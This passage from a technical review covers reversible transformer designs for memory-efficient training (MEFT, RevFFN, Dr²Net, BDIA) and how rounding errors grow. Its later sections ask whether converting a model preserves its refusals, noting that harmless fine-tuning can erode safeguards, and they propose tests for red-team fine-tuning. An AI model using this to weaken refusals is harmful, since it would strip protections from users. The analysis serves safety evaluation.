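F and G can be any functions, for example attention and the feed-forward block, and λ and β are fixed scaling factors. Given the outputs, the software recovers the inputs in the opposite order:

x₂ = (y₂ − G(y₁)) / β
x₁ = (y₁ − F(x₂)) / λ

For example, suppose λ and β are both 1, F and G both square their input, and the inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2. The forward pass gives y₁ = 1 + (−2)² = 5 and y₂ = −2 + 5² = 23. To recover the inputs, the software recomputes y₁² and subtracts it from y₂, which gives x₂ = 23 − 25 = −2. It then recomputes x₂² and subtracts it from y₁, which gives x₁ = 5 − 4 = 1.

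The inversion works even though squaring cannot be undone (2 and −2 both give 4), because it only repeats the squaring on a number it already has. An ordinary transformer layer, which adds its result to its own input, y = x + F(x), is not guaranteed to be invertible. If F squares its input, an output of 2 could have come from x = 1 or x = −2.

During training, the software stores only the two outputs of the last layer. The backward pass then treats each layer as follows:

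1. It runs G on y₁ again, this time keeping G's internal activations, and computes the gradients for G.
2. It subtracts G's output from y₂ and divides by β to recover x₂.
3. It does the same with F to get F's gradients and x₁.
4. It deletes the layer's activations and uses x₁ and x₂ as the outputs of the layer below.

At any moment, memory holds one pair of streams and the internal activations of one F or G, so activation memory does not grow with the number of layers. It still grows with text length and batch size, and the method does not change the memory needed for weights, gradients and optimiser state. In the example model, two streams of full width would take 34 MB, and the total with working space would be about 0.3 GB, compared with 0.8 GB for checkpointing. If the model had 120 layers, checkpointing would need 2 GB for the layer inputs, while the streams would still take 34 MB.

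A reversible network needs about as much recomputation as checkpointing. *PaReprop* (2023) reduces the delay by recovering the inputs of the layer below while computing the gradients of the current layer, which works because the recovery does not depend on those gradients. The larger drawback is that most existing models are not reversible and must be converted, which can change their behaviour. Rounding also makes the recovered activations differ slightly from the originals.

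### Reversible models trained from scratch

Building a model to be reversible from the start avoids the conversion problem. Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, did this with a rule that uses the outputs of two successive layers in place of two streams:

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ₋₁ + 2Δ·f(pₙ)

Here p is the hidden state, f is the attention and feed-forward computation of one layer, and Δ is a fixed step size. Given pₙ₊₁ and pₙ, the software can recompute f(pₙ) and subtract to get pₙ₋₁. The main experiments used a variant that blends the two earlier states, a·pₙ₋₁ + (1 − a)·pₙ, before adding the new term.

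Gal and colleagues trained two sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, on general web text. At 124 million parameters, the reversible version had a slightly higher loss on held-out text than the standard one (2.915 against 2.902). At 772 million, its loss was lower (2.618 against 2.699). Reversibility evidently did no serious harm at these sizes. Their multiple-choice tests add little evidence, because both kinds of model often scored close to chance. On WinoGrande, which offers two options per question, the two larger models scored 50.2% and 50.3%.

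The memory results are more striking. On five types of GPU, the reversible model could train with batches 9.3 to 9.9 times as large as the standard model's, for example 257 texts instead of 26 on an H100. Gal and colleagues estimate that recomputation adds 30–50% to the computation. The larger batches more than made up for it in their speed tests, which used narrow models with a width of 512:

| Layers | Largest batch, standard | Largest batch, reversible | Texts per second, standard | Texts per second, reversible | Gain |
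|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 326 | 1,550 | 488.8 | 590.0 | 20.7% |
| 32 | 176 | 1,374 | 263.1 | 326.6 | 24.1% |
| 64 | 88 | 1,076 | 113.7 | 169.1 | 48.8% |
| 96 | 52 | 874 | 57.0 | 114.5 | 101.0% |

The standard model's batches shrank quickly with depth, which left more of the chip idle. The reversible model's largest batch also fell by 44% between 16 and 96 layers, although its activation memory should not depend on depth. Deeper models have more weights and optimiser state, but these would probably explain less than half of the drop, even on the paper's smallest GPU (24 GB).

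Gal and colleagues compare their reversible model with a standard model that they describe as storing all its intermediate activations, and they report no run with gradient checkpointing. They mention recomputation only to point out that their own method doesn't need to store any activations. By the calculation for the example model, checkpointing alone would reduce activation memory about elevenfold. The tenfold increase in batch size and the gains in speed are therefore no evidence that a reversible model can train with larger batches, or faster, than a checkpointed one.

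Liao and colleagues compared reversible fine-tuning against checkpointing on a small model, BERT-base. The reversible model with adapters used 11% less activation memory than LoRA with checkpointing (2.33 GB against 2.62 GB) but ran 7% slower (33.5 texts per second against 36.1). The memory gap widened with longer texts and larger batches. It should widen further in deeper models, because checkpointing stores the input to each layer and BERT-base has only 12 layers. For a model of ordinary depth, checkpointing already provides most of the memory saving.

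### A reversible model with 120 billion parameters

Gal and colleagues left very large models to future work. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) reports using their approach for LightningLM, a mixture-of-experts model with 118.67 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through a few of them. LightningLM's router selects 12 of 460 experts in each of 20 layers, so one token uses only 5.93 billion parameters. Shravan grew the model in stages from one with 1.78 billion parameters, copying the trained weights into each larger version.

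The final stage ran on a single machine with eight GPUs of NVIDIA's B200/B300 generation, in batches of 64 texts of 8,192 tokens. Shravan stored the experts, which make up most of the model, in 8 bits and trained rank-16 adapters with 2.26 billion parameters in total, instead of training the experts' weights directly. This reduced the optimiser state for the experts by a factor of about 45. Reversibility and compressed weights therefore both helped the run fit in memory.

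Training processed about 17,000 to 17,600 tokens per second, including time spent saving files. The released version comes from step 5,161, after about 2.7 billion tokens, which would take just under two days at that speed. Pre-training a large model usually takes trillions of tokens. The training loss was about 2.40 at the end of the run on general text and averaged 1.78 over the 100 steps before the released version. The two values are not comparable because the later run used questions and answers and counted the loss only on the answers. Shravan gives no benchmark scores, so the report documents that such a run is feasible but not how good the resulting model is.

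Shravan had to switch off dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, because the backward pass could not reproduce the random choices. Because the weights were spread over several GPUs, the software had to collect them again for each recomputation. One version of the underlying training software also leaked about 15 GB of memory per step, which crashed the run by the fourth step. The work is harder to repeat because the update rule printed in the report differs from the one Gal and colleagues use and can't be undone by subtraction, although the listed settings do fit Gal and colleagues' rule.

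The direct memory comparison used the smallest model. On eight 40 GB GPUs, the standard version did not fit in memory with batches larger than 8, while the reversible version ran with batches of 32 and left 25 to 29 GB free per GPU. On 80 GB GPUs, the standard version also fitted with batches of 32 and ran faster, so Shravan trained the released small model without reversibility.

Shravan did not train a non-reversible version of the largest model for comparison, arguing that it would not have fitted in memory. That is plausible for a version that stores every activation, but less so for one with checkpointing. With checkpointing, each of the eight GPUs would have had to store 20 layer inputs for eight texts, or about 11 GB, if they shared the batch equally. A B200 has more than 160 GB of memory, so checkpointing might well have been enough.

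## Can an existing model be made reversible and still behave as it did?

*The Reversible Residual Network* (Gomez, Ren and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first reversible residual networks, image classifiers that were reversible from the start of training and nearly as accurate as ordinary networks of equal size. Converting an existing language model is harder because each layer has learned to work with the output of the layer below.

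A simple conversion goes wrong in the first layer. Let h₀ be the layer's input, u the output of its attention block and m the output of its feed-forward block. An ordinary layer passes on h₁ = h₀ + u + m. In a two-stream layer with attention as F, feed-forward as G and both scaling factors at 1, the streams come out as h₀ + u and h₀ + m. The second layer's attention block takes the second stream as input, which lacks u and so differs from the input it was trained on. Later layers add to the difference.

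Liao et al., Gal et al. and Liu et al. have each published a method for avoiding this problem in language models, but tested it only on ordinary tasks.

### The starting point hypothesis

Liao and colleagues hypothesise that a modified model can match full fine-tuning only if its new parameters preserve the starting point, meaning that the model still computes what the unmodified model does when training begins. If an original layer outputs h, the modified layer should then output h + δ, with δ close to zero.

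Their main evidence is the RoBERTa-base experiment in which LoRA adapters with a non-zero start did worse than a network with random weights. Those adapters began by adding the same constant c to every entry of a weight matrix. Liao and colleagues then kept the same adapter matrices but made the scale α trainable and started it at zero, so the adapter initially contributed nothing. All results improved greatly, which suggests that the damage came from the disturbed output rather than from poorly chosen values inside the adapter.

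A second experiment used (IA)³, whose multipliers normally start at 1. Scores fell as Liao and colleagues moved the starting value, c, towards 0. When they added a factor of 1/c to cancel the change, scores recovered, and a few beat those from the usual initialisation.

The LoRA disturbance was crude. At RoBERTa-base's width of 768, a square matrix filled with the constant c can stretch an input by a factor of 768c, which is almost eight even when c is 0.01. The experiment is good evidence that a large disturbance ruins fine-tuning, but it doesn't establish a threshold below which a disturbance is harmless. It also measured only how well the model learned a new task, and a model can do that well while losing behaviour that nobody tested.

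### MEFT: building reversible layers around pretrained ones

Liao and colleagues used the hypothesis to design three conversions, which they call MEFT (memory-efficient fine-tuning). The pretrained weights stay frozen and only the adapters are trained. In the first design, MEFT₁, F is a whole pretrained layer with an adapter inside it, and G is another adapter. The adapters start with small random weights, so their output is close to zero at first.

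Both streams start as h₀, the model's embedded input. In the two-stream equations, the first layer then gives

y₁ = λh₀ + F(h₀) ≈ λh₀ + h₁
y₂ = βh₀ + G(y₁) ≈ βh₀

With λ close to zero, y₁ is close to h₁, which is what the second pretrained layer expects. But that layer reads the second stream, which holds βh₀. MEFT₁ therefore switches the streams before passing them on, and the second layer gives

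y₁ = λβh₀ + F(h₁) ≈ h₂
y₂ = βh₁ + G(y₁) ≈ βh₁

This pattern repeats through every layer. After each switch, the second stream holds roughly the state the original model would have at that depth, and the first stream holds the state from one layer earlier, which the backward pass needs to invert the layer.

| Design | F | G | λ | β | Streams switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEFT₁ | Pretrained layer | Adapter | Near 0 | 1 | Yes |
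| MEFT₂ | Adapter | Pretrained layer | 1 | Near 0 | Yes |
| MEFT₃ | Attention block | Feed-forward block | Near 0 | Near 0 | No |

MEFT₂ swaps the roles of F and G. MEFT₃ splits the pretrained layer between them, with an adapter in each part. It needs no switch, because the second stream already holds the layer's full output, but both its scaling factors must be small.

### A scaling factor of 0.1 is not zero

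The small factors cannot be zero, because the backward pass divides by them. Liao and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.1 for every design and language model. With activations stored normally, factors of 0.05 and 0.1 gave better scores than full fine-tuning, and larger factors clearly lowered them. For an image classifier they used 0.3, because training was unstable with smaller values.

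The converted model therefore starts close to the original but does not match it exactly. From the second layer of MEFT₁ onwards, each output includes a tenth of the state from two layers earlier, and the effect accumulates. Suppose each layer simply passed on its input, starting with the number 1. An ordinary stack would give 1 at every layer, while the converted stack would give 1.1, 1.2, 1.31 and 1.43 at the first four layers and 2.03 at the eighth. Real transformers regularly rescale their hidden states, which removes this uniform growth, but rescaling cannot separate the older state from the newer one once they are mixed.

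The two final streams must also be combined before they reach the output head. For classification, Liao and colleagues average them and feed the result to a new head. With MEFT₁, that average is about half the last layer's state and half the state below it. This mixture does little harm because the new head is trained from scratch anyway. A generative model already has a head trained to turn the last hidden state into scores for the next token, and averaging would disrupt its predictions. For these models, the appendix specifies γx₁ + x₂ as the head's input, where γ is 0.1. With N layers, this is roughly h_N + 0.1·h_{N−1}, the correct final state plus a tenth of the one before it.

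A chat model produces its refusals through such a head, so the conversion would slightly shift the probability of a refusal before any training. The inversion does not need γ to be above zero, because the software keeps both final streams in memory whatever the value of γ. Setting γ to zero would remove this particular disturbance, and the only drawback would be that the last layer's G adapter would receive no gradient.

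### What MEFT saved and how it scored

The table gives activation memory for BERT-base and its average score on eight of the nine tasks in GLUE, a collection of English language tests. The models in the MEFT rows recompute their activations using 32-bit numbers.

| Method | Activation memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 14.98 GB | 83.2 |
| LoRA | 13.02 GB | 81.5 |
| MEFT₁ | 2.33 GB | 83.2 |
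| MEFT₂ | 3.11 GB | 83.2 |
| MEFT₃ | 2.57 GB | 81.1 |

MEFT₁ matched full fine-tuning with 84% less activation memory. Liao and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper but reported their own best result from a search over settings, so differences of a few tenths mean little. When they stored MEFT's activations instead of recomputing them, all three designs did better, and MEFT₃ moved from last place to first with a score of 84.2. The approximate starting point evidently did no harm on these tasks. Rounding error probably put MEFT₃ last when activations were recomputed, because dividing by 0.1 twice in every layer amplifies that error.

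The study's only generative models are from OPT, Meta's family of openly available models. For the 24-layer OPT-1.3B, Liao and colleagues left the bottom eight layers unadapted and made the middle eight reversible. They stored activations for the top eight because errors accumulate in deep reversible stacks. MEFT₁ used 4.05 GB for activations, compared with 6.27 GB for LoRA on the same 16 upper layers. An epoch, one pass through the training data, took 45.2 seconds with MEFT₁ and 36.6 with LoRA. Average accuracy on five question-answering tests was 57.3% for MEFT₁, 57.4% for LoRA and 57.6% for full fine-tuning.

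The differences on individual tasks were larger than those averages suggest. MEFT₁ scored 4.1 points above LoRA on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 3.0 points below it on ARC-Easy, another science test. Each result comes from a single run, so these gaps could be due to the conversion or to chance. Liao and colleagues also report that a converted OPT-6.7B beat full fine-tuning of a smaller model by a wide margin for the same activation memory. The larger model scored 61.7% and the smaller one 57.6%, but the larger model already scored 58.0% before any fine-tuning.

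MEFT leaves the original weights unchanged, so a developer can always go back to the old model. But the trained adapters work only in the two-stream arrangement, so a developer can't merge them into the original layers as with LoRA, and anyone who uses the fine-tuned model has to run the converted architecture.

### Leaving the original behind during training

Work on images and video offers an independent test of the same idea. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr²Net*, a different group from the one behind GaLore, add a second shortcut to each layer of a pretrained network:

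xₙ = F(xₙ₋₁) + α·xₙ₋₁ + β·xₙ₋₂

With α at 1 and β at 0, this is the original network. But the inversion divides by β, so training starts with β at 0.1. Apart from the adapters, this is essentially the same compromise as MEFT₁ with λ at 0.1.

They then differ in that Dr²Net gradually lowers α and raises β during fine-tuning, for example to 0.3 and 0.7, because gradients computed with a small β are less accurate. The accuracy results below are for recognising actions in short videos, where an answer counts as correct if the right action is among the model's five best guesses.

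| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 90.3% |
| Reversible network trained from scratch | 56.8% |
| Reversible network with rewired shortcuts, given the pretrained weights | 78.9% |
| α fixed at 1 and β at 0.1 | 53.1% |
| α and β changing during training (Dr²Net) | 89.0% |

Dr²Net needed 6.0 GB where ordinary fine-tuning needed 29.3 GB. The simple conversion in the third row, which ignores the starting point, lost more than 11 points. The version that began close to the original and stayed there did worse than both the simple conversion and training from scratch, so a good starting point was not enough on this task without accurate gradients. The penalty for fixed coefficients varied widely, and was less than one point when the task was to find actions in long videos.

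Zhao and colleagues argue that staying close to the original model matters most at the start of fine-tuning and less once the network has adapted. This makes sense if the trainer cares only about the new task. But a developer who wants to add one refusal to a model and keep all its existing ones has a reason to stay close to the original until the end, and Dr²Net is designed to move away from it.

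### Estimating the previous state

The method of Gal and colleagues keeps the pretrained layers and adds no adapters. It starts from the rule for an ordinary model, pₙ₊₁ = pₙ + fₙ(pₙ), where p is the hidden state and f is everything a layer adds to it. The layer below followed the same rule, so pₙ equals pₙ₋₁ + fₙ₋₁(pₙ₋₁). Replacing a share a of pₙ with that expression gives

pₙ₊₁ = a·pₙ₋₁ + (1 − a)·pₙ + fₙ(pₙ) + a·fₙ₋₁(pₙ₋₁)

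Nothing has changed yet, because this is the original model in a longer form. It now resembles the reversible rule that Gal and colleagues use when training from scratch, in which each state depends on the two before it. The software still can't solve it for pₙ₋₁, which appears both on its own and inside fₙ₋₁. The conversion therefore replaces the copy inside fₙ₋₁ with an estimate made from pₙ:

p̂ₙ₋₁ = pₙ − fₙ₋₁(pₙ)
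pₙ₊₁ = a·pₙ₋₁ + (1 − a)·pₙ + fₙ(pₙ) + a·fₙ₋₁(p̂ₙ₋₁)

Every term except the first now depends only on pₙ. The software can therefore recover pₙ₋₁ by computing those terms from pₙ, subtracting them from pₙ₊₁ and dividing by a.

The conversion rule given here is the form Gal and colleagues use in their error analysis. Where they state the rule, they print the estimate in the first term as well. That cannot be what they intend, because pₙ₊₁ would then depend on pₙ alone and the backward pass could not recover pₙ₋₁ by subtraction.

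The estimate also roughly triples the computation in a forward pass, because each step runs fₙ once and fₙ₋₁ twice, whereas the original model runs a single layer. The paper's memory and speed measurements are for models trained from scratch, not converted ones.

### How large the error is

A linear layer shows how good the estimate is. Suppose fₙ₋₁ multiplies its input by a matrix A, and write p for pₙ₋₁ and I for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Then

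pₙ = p + Ap
p̂ = pₙ − Apₙ = (I − A)(I + A)p = p − A²p

The estimate is off by −A²p. The conversion multiplies it by A and then by a, so the error in the next state is

a·A(p̂ − p) = −a·A³p

The paper's formula gives a different result, (1 − a)Ap + a·A³p, apparently because one term is missing a factor of a. The two results agree in size only when a is 1. For other values of a, if A is small, the printed formula makes the conversion look worse than it is, because A³ shrinks much faster than A.

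The norm of A is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Gal and colleagues draw a from values around 1 and −1 in their stability analysis, so a = 1 is a reasonable case to work through. The error is then at most 0.3³, or 2.7% of the size of p, when the norm is 0.3, but it can reach 173% when the norm is 1.2. The estimate of p can even have the wrong sign. If p is 1 and A multiplies by 1.2, the next state is 2.2 and the estimate is 2.2 − 2.64 = −0.44.

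A trainer can refine the estimate by repeating the calculation, each time applying fₙ₋₁ to the latest estimate instead of to pₙ. In the linear case, each repetition multiplies the error by another factor of A. Two repetitions reduce the maximum error from 2.7% to 0.24% when the norm is 0.3, but raise it from 173% to 249% when the norm is 1.2. Refinement therefore helps only where the layer makes small changes, and each repetition runs the layer once more. Gal and colleagues expect the conversion to work for many models because, they say, residual networks often make small updates, but they give no measured norms for the models they converted. Even small errors pass into every later layer.

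### Training the converted model to match the original

To correct what remains, Gal and colleagues fine-tune the converted model on the outputs of the original, which stays frozen. Both models receive the same text, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token probabilities. This divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

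TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, was made reversible using 80,000 examples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The original and reversible versions were then given five multiple-choice tests without further training.

| Test | Original | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 72.09% | 70.24% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 50.88% | 50.35% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 27.76% | 26.75% |
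| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 38.20% | 35.60% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 50.36% | 51.62% |

Four of the five scores fell after conversion. The exception was WinoGrande, where both versions scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. PIQA also has two options per question, so its drop is larger than it looks. The original scored 22.09 points above chance and the converted model 20.24, a loss of about 8% of the original's margin above chance.

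The second conversion provides better evidence because the test was much bigger. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 50.36% on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, which covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. After two passes through WikiText, the converted version scored 49.00%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.42 points, so the drop of 1.36 points is probably real. Accuracy fell in 39 subjects, stayed the same in eight and rose in ten. In professional law, the subject with the most questions, it fell from 36.8% to 34.5%.

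A loss of this size would be acceptable in many projects, and Gal and colleagues fairly describe the two versions as performing very similarly. But the loss occurs before any useful fine-tuning has begun, so a trainer who starts from the converted model has to add it to any loss from the fine-tuning itself.

### RevFFN: half-width streams

Liu and colleagues developed *RevFFN* (2025) for mixture-of-experts models. Instead of keeping two streams of full width, RevFFN cuts the hidden state in half. One half, X₁, supplies the attention queries, which the attention block compares with keys to decide how strongly tokens influence one another. The other half, X₂, supplies the keys and values:

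Y₁ = X₁ + Attention(X₁, X₂)
Y₂ = X₂ + FeedForward(Y₁)

The pretrained blocks require full-width inputs, so a small trainable matrix expands each half before it enters a block, and another shrinks the block's output.

X₂ is easy to recover by recomputing FeedForward(Y₁) and subtracting it. X₁ is harder to recover because it equals Y₁ − Attention(X₁, X₂), which itself depends on X₁. Liu and colleagues substitute Y₁ for the unknown X₁ and run attention once. They state that the remaining error is below machine epsilon, the relative spacing of the numbers a computer can store, but they show no measurements. This seems optimistic, judging by the linear case. If attention responded to X₁ like a matrix with a norm of 0.3, one iteration could leave an error of 9%. The norm would have to be about 0.0003 to bring the error below the spacing of 32-bit numbers. If the queries also came from X₂, the inversion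 would be exact apart from rounding.

RevFFN also gives up the starting point. No choice of the expanding matrix can rebuild a full hidden state from half of its numbers, so the pretrained blocks receive inputs they never saw before. Training has two stages to deal with this. In the warm-up, only the new matrices train. In the second stage the rest of the model trains with them, apart from the routers. The MMLU scores of Qwen1.5-MoE, after training on 15,000 general instructions, show how much each stage contributed:

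| Version | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Original model | 62.4% |
| RevFFN, warm-up only | 54.5% |
| RevFFN without warm-up | 57.1% |
| RevFFN, both stages | 66.7% |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 66.1% |

The warm-up-only result is the most informative for a developer who wants to keep a model's behaviour. After the new matrices were trained, with all the original weights still in place, the model scored 7.9 points lower than before the conversion. Skipping the warm-up also left it below the original, by 5.3 points. With both stages, it ended slightly ahead of ordinary fine-tuning, so it must have relearned a good deal along the way. Training on general instructions may well be enough to restore exam knowledge, but it would not necessarily restore refusals, which such data do little to teach.

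The RevFFN model did not regain all of the original's abilities. Its average score on a set of multilingual tests was 38.8%, down from the original's 40.4%. The paper's text claims that RevFFN beat every other method on these tests too, but its table shows 39.5% for ordinary full fine-tuning, with LOMO and GaLore scoring between that and RevFFN.

Liu and colleagues also write that RevFFN lowers peak memory by 49% compared with full fine-tuning with recomputation, but the figures in their table, 39.5 GB and 65.4 GB, give a reduction of 40%. LoRA used 18.2 GB, less than half as much as RevFFN, and processed three times as many texts per second. The RevFFN figure is as doubtful as the others from this experiment, because the model's weights, gradients and Adam averages alone would take more than 110 GB even if they were all stored as 16-bit numbers.

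### Refusals

None of the three papers on language models tested whether a converted model still refuses the requests it refused before. Liao and colleagues measured classification and question answering, and left instruction fine-tuning to future work. Gal and colleagues used multiple-choice tests. Liu and colleagues came closest to ordinary chat use with MT-Bench, which scores conversations, but it measures how helpful the answers are, not which requests the model declines. Shravan also published no comparison of how the much larger LightningLM behaved before and after the change to a reversible design.

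Close agreement between the original and converted models on general text is weak evidence that they refuse the same requests, because a refusal can depend on a few tokens at the start of an answer. Suppose the original model assigns a 60% probability to opening with a refusal and 40% to opening with help, while the converted model assigns 45% and 55%. The divergence for that token is only about 0.05, which would hardly affect an average over thousands of tokens of encyclopaedia text. But a system that always picks the most likely opening would now answer a request it used to decline.

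Matching on WikiText also trains the model further on harmless data, which Bach and colleagues found can weaken safeguards. The risk is probably smaller here, because a converted model learns to reproduce the original's probabilities, whereas their model learned from new answers. A developer could reduce it further by adding harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them, to the texts used for matching. Nobody would need to write answers to these requests, since the original model supplies the targets. Gal and colleagues suggest designing better objectives for the conversion but did not try this one.

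Testing for the problem would take little compute. An evaluator could send the same requests to the original and the converted model before any other fine-tuning and count how many decisions change in each direction. Repeating the count after fine-tuning, and comparing it with a control run that fine-tunes the unconverted model using gradient checkpointing, would separate the effect of the conversion from the effect of the training data. Without the first count, a red-team fine-tuning run on a converted model could make safeguards look easier to remove than they are, because the conversion might already have removed some of them.

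Checkpointing requires no conversion, and on BERT-base it came within 0.3 GB of MEFT₁'s activation memory. For a safety team fine-tuning a model of ordinary depth, that is a small memory saving for a conversion whose effect on refusals is unknown.

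## How do rounding and low precision change what is preserved?

Inverting a reversible layer recovers its inputs exactly only if the computer stores every number exactly. In practice, the computer rounds numbers, which distorts the recovered activations. Rounding also changes a model's weights when someone compresses the model or merges an adapter into it. The evidence on activations comes from ordinary tasks, but several papers on compressed weights measured refusals directly.

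### The spacing of floating-point numbers

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fraction and an exponent that sets its scale. In a format with p fraction bits, adjacent values between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹ are 2ᵏ⁻ᵖ apart, so the gaps between large numbers are wider than those between small ones.

| Format | Fraction bits | Spacing just above 1 | Spacing near 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32-bit) | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000000019 |
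| FP16 (16-bit) | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.000015 |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.00012 |

BF16 has a shorter fraction than FP16 because it uses more bits for the exponent, which lets it hold much larger and much smaller numbers.

Rounding moves a number by at most half the gap between neighboring representable values, but the error becomes a problem when a later calculation enlarges it. Suppose a reversible layer computes y₁ = λx₁ + F(x₂) with λ = 0.1, x₁ = 1 and F(x₂) = 10. The exact result is 10.1, but FP16 values between 8 and 16 are 1/128 apart, so the computer stores 10.1016. To recover x₁, it subtracts 10 and divides by 0.1, which gives 1.016 instead of 1. The division makes the rounding error ten times larger, from 0.0016 to 0.016.

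### Why MEFT enlarges rounding errors

In MEFT, the conversion by Liao and colleagues, the backward pass divides by λ. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 would bring the starting point closer to the original model, but the division would then multiply each rounding error by 100 instead of 10.

How fast errors build up over several layers depends on the switching of the two streams. In MEFT₁, F is a whole pretrained layer and β is 1. When training begins, the adapters contribute almost nothing. If hₙ is the state after layer n, the forward pass and its inverse are then

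hₙ₊₁ = λhₙ₋₁ + F(hₙ)
hₙ₋₁ = (hₙ₊₁ − F(hₙ)) / λ

Let eₙ be the error in the recovered hₙ, and suppose F multiplies small errors by f. With λ = 0.1,

eₙ₋₁ = 10eₙ₊₁ − 10f·eₙ

If f were 0, an error would grow tenfold every two layers, or about 3.2 times per layer, because the switch sends each stream through the division only every other time. But a pretrained layer adds its result to its input, so errors in the input tend to pass through. If f is 1, an error of 1 in the top state becomes 10, −100, 1,100 and −12,000 in successive recovered states. The growth settles at a factor of 10.9 per layer, the worst case for any f between −1 and 1.

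| Effect of F on errors in its input | Growth per layer | After 8 layers | After 16 layers | After 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes them (f = 0) | 3.2 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| Passes them on in full (f = 1) | 10.9 | 2 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10²⁴ |

Rounding to FP32 changes a number by up to about 6 parts in 100 million. By this estimate, that error would grow as large as the activation itself after 14 or 15 layers in the first case and after seven in the second. An FP16 rounding error would grow that large after about seven layers in the first case and three in the second. MEFT₃ divides by 0.1 twice in every layer, and its growth factor can exceed 100.

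### What Liao and colleagues observed

Liao and colleagues measured reconstruction error on RevViT, a reversible image classifier. They fed the same random noise through the network twice, once storing the activations and once recomputing them, and compared the first layer's gradients. With eight layers and both scaling factors at 1, the gradients differed by only about 10⁻⁸. Adding layers increased the difference slightly, while lowering either factor below 1 increased it sharply. Larger initial weights also increased the difference.

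The only results reported for the converted language models are task scores. The table gives RoBERTa-large's average over eight language tasks and its results on CoLA, the task on which MEFT₁ lost most. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Method | Activation memory | Average | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.05 GB | 88.9 | 68.0 |
| LoRA | 4.72 GB | 88.6 | 68.2 |
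| MEFT₁, activations stored | 4.81 GB | 89.6 | 69.9 |
| MEFT₁, recomputed, 32-bit | 2.25 GB | 88.9 | 66.1 |
| MEFT₁, recomputed, 16-bit | 1.73 GB | 87.8 | 63.3 |

The run with stored activations also used 16-bit training, so low precision did no visible harm by itself. The average loss of 1.8 points came from combining low precision with inversion. Using 32-bit numbers recovered more than half of that loss but took about 20% more time. The loss also varied by task. Scores fell by 6.6 points on CoLA and by 0.9 on SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell if a film review is positive.

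All these MEFT₁ runs made only 16 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers reversible. Scores dropped sharply when all 24 were reversible, but with 16 or fewer they were better than those of full fine-tuning on the four tasks used for this test. The other eight layers stored their activations and had to be placed above the reversible ones. If they were below, reconstruction errors in the reversible layers would distort the gradients passed down to them, even though their own activations were exact.

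The scores were much better than the growth estimates would suggest. By those estimates, the lowest of 16 reversible layers should have recovered mostly noise, especially in 16-bit training. This may be because the upper layers still received good gradients and learned most of the task. Adam would also have limited the harm in the lower layers, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. If so, a good task score doesn't mean that the whole network received correct gradients. In safety training, some adapters could be changing almost at random while the measured refusal rate improved.

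### When errors grow in neither direction

Gal and colleagues worked out when a reversible network is stable both forwards and backwards. They replaced each layer with a simple multiplication, a standard way to test stability. For a two-stream network in which F multiplies its input by f and G by g, they require

|λβ| = 1 and |λ + β + f·g| ≤ 2

The first condition follows from the inversion. Each layer has two independent growth factors, one for each stream or mixture of streams, and their product always has size λβ. If λβ is below 1, at least one factor is below 1, and the corresponding stream or mixture grows when the layer is inverted. λβ is 0.1 for MEFT₁ and 0.01 for MEFT₃, so no choice of F and G could make either stable.

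Setting both scaling factors to 1 satisfies the first condition but not necessarily the second. When f and g are both 0.5, the sum is 2.25, and errors can grow by a factor of 1.64 per layer in either direction. Stability requires F and G to partly counteract each other, with f·g between −4 and 0.

Gal and colleagues derive the condition |a| = 1 for their own one-stream rule, in which each state includes a times the state two layers earlier. They also find that each layer's response must have a particular mathematical form, which real layers are unlikely to have in every direction, and they describe reversible networks as typically only marginally stable. They acknowledge that rounding errors could accumulate catastrophically if such a rule had to solve a physical equation accurately, but argue that learning from noisy data tolerates such errors better. They report no measured reconstruction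 errors.

Their conversion of existing models avoids most of MEFT's problem because it divides by a number close to 1 or −1, but its estimate of the earlier state changes what the model computes. Dr²Net's rising divisor has a similar drawback. Each method loses some accuracy, either in the gradients or in how closely it matches the original model.

### Exact inversion with one stored bit

Inversion can be exact if the software keeps the information that rounding would destroy. Zhang, Lewis and Kleijn (2024), in *On Exact Bit-level Reversible Transformers Without Changing Architectures*, did this with the BDIA-transformer, named after a technique called bidirectional integration approximation. During training, it computes

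xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + hₖ(xₖ) + γ·[hₖ(xₖ) − (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)]

where hₖ is everything that block k adds to its input. The software sets γ to 0.5 or −0.5 at random for each training example and block. When someone uses the trained model, γ is 0 and the formula reduces to an ordinary transformer block.

Recovering xₖ₋₁ requires dividing by γ, which doubles any error at every block. Zhang and colleagues found that this error built up considerably in a 12-block GPT-2. They therefore round every activation to a multiple of 1/512, so that the software works with whole numbers of steps of that size. Each block then loses only whether xₖ₋₁ was an odd or even number of steps, because half of an odd number is not a whole number. One stored bit per activation records this.

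For example, suppose γ is 0.5, xₖ₋₁ is 7 steps and the rest of the formula rounds to 10 steps. Since 7 is odd, the software stores a 1, raises 7 to 8, halves it to get 4 and outputs 14. In the backward pass, it recomputes the 10, subtracts it from 14 to get 4, doubles that to get 8 and subtracts the stored 1. This recovers 7 exactly, as long as the software gets the same 10 both times.

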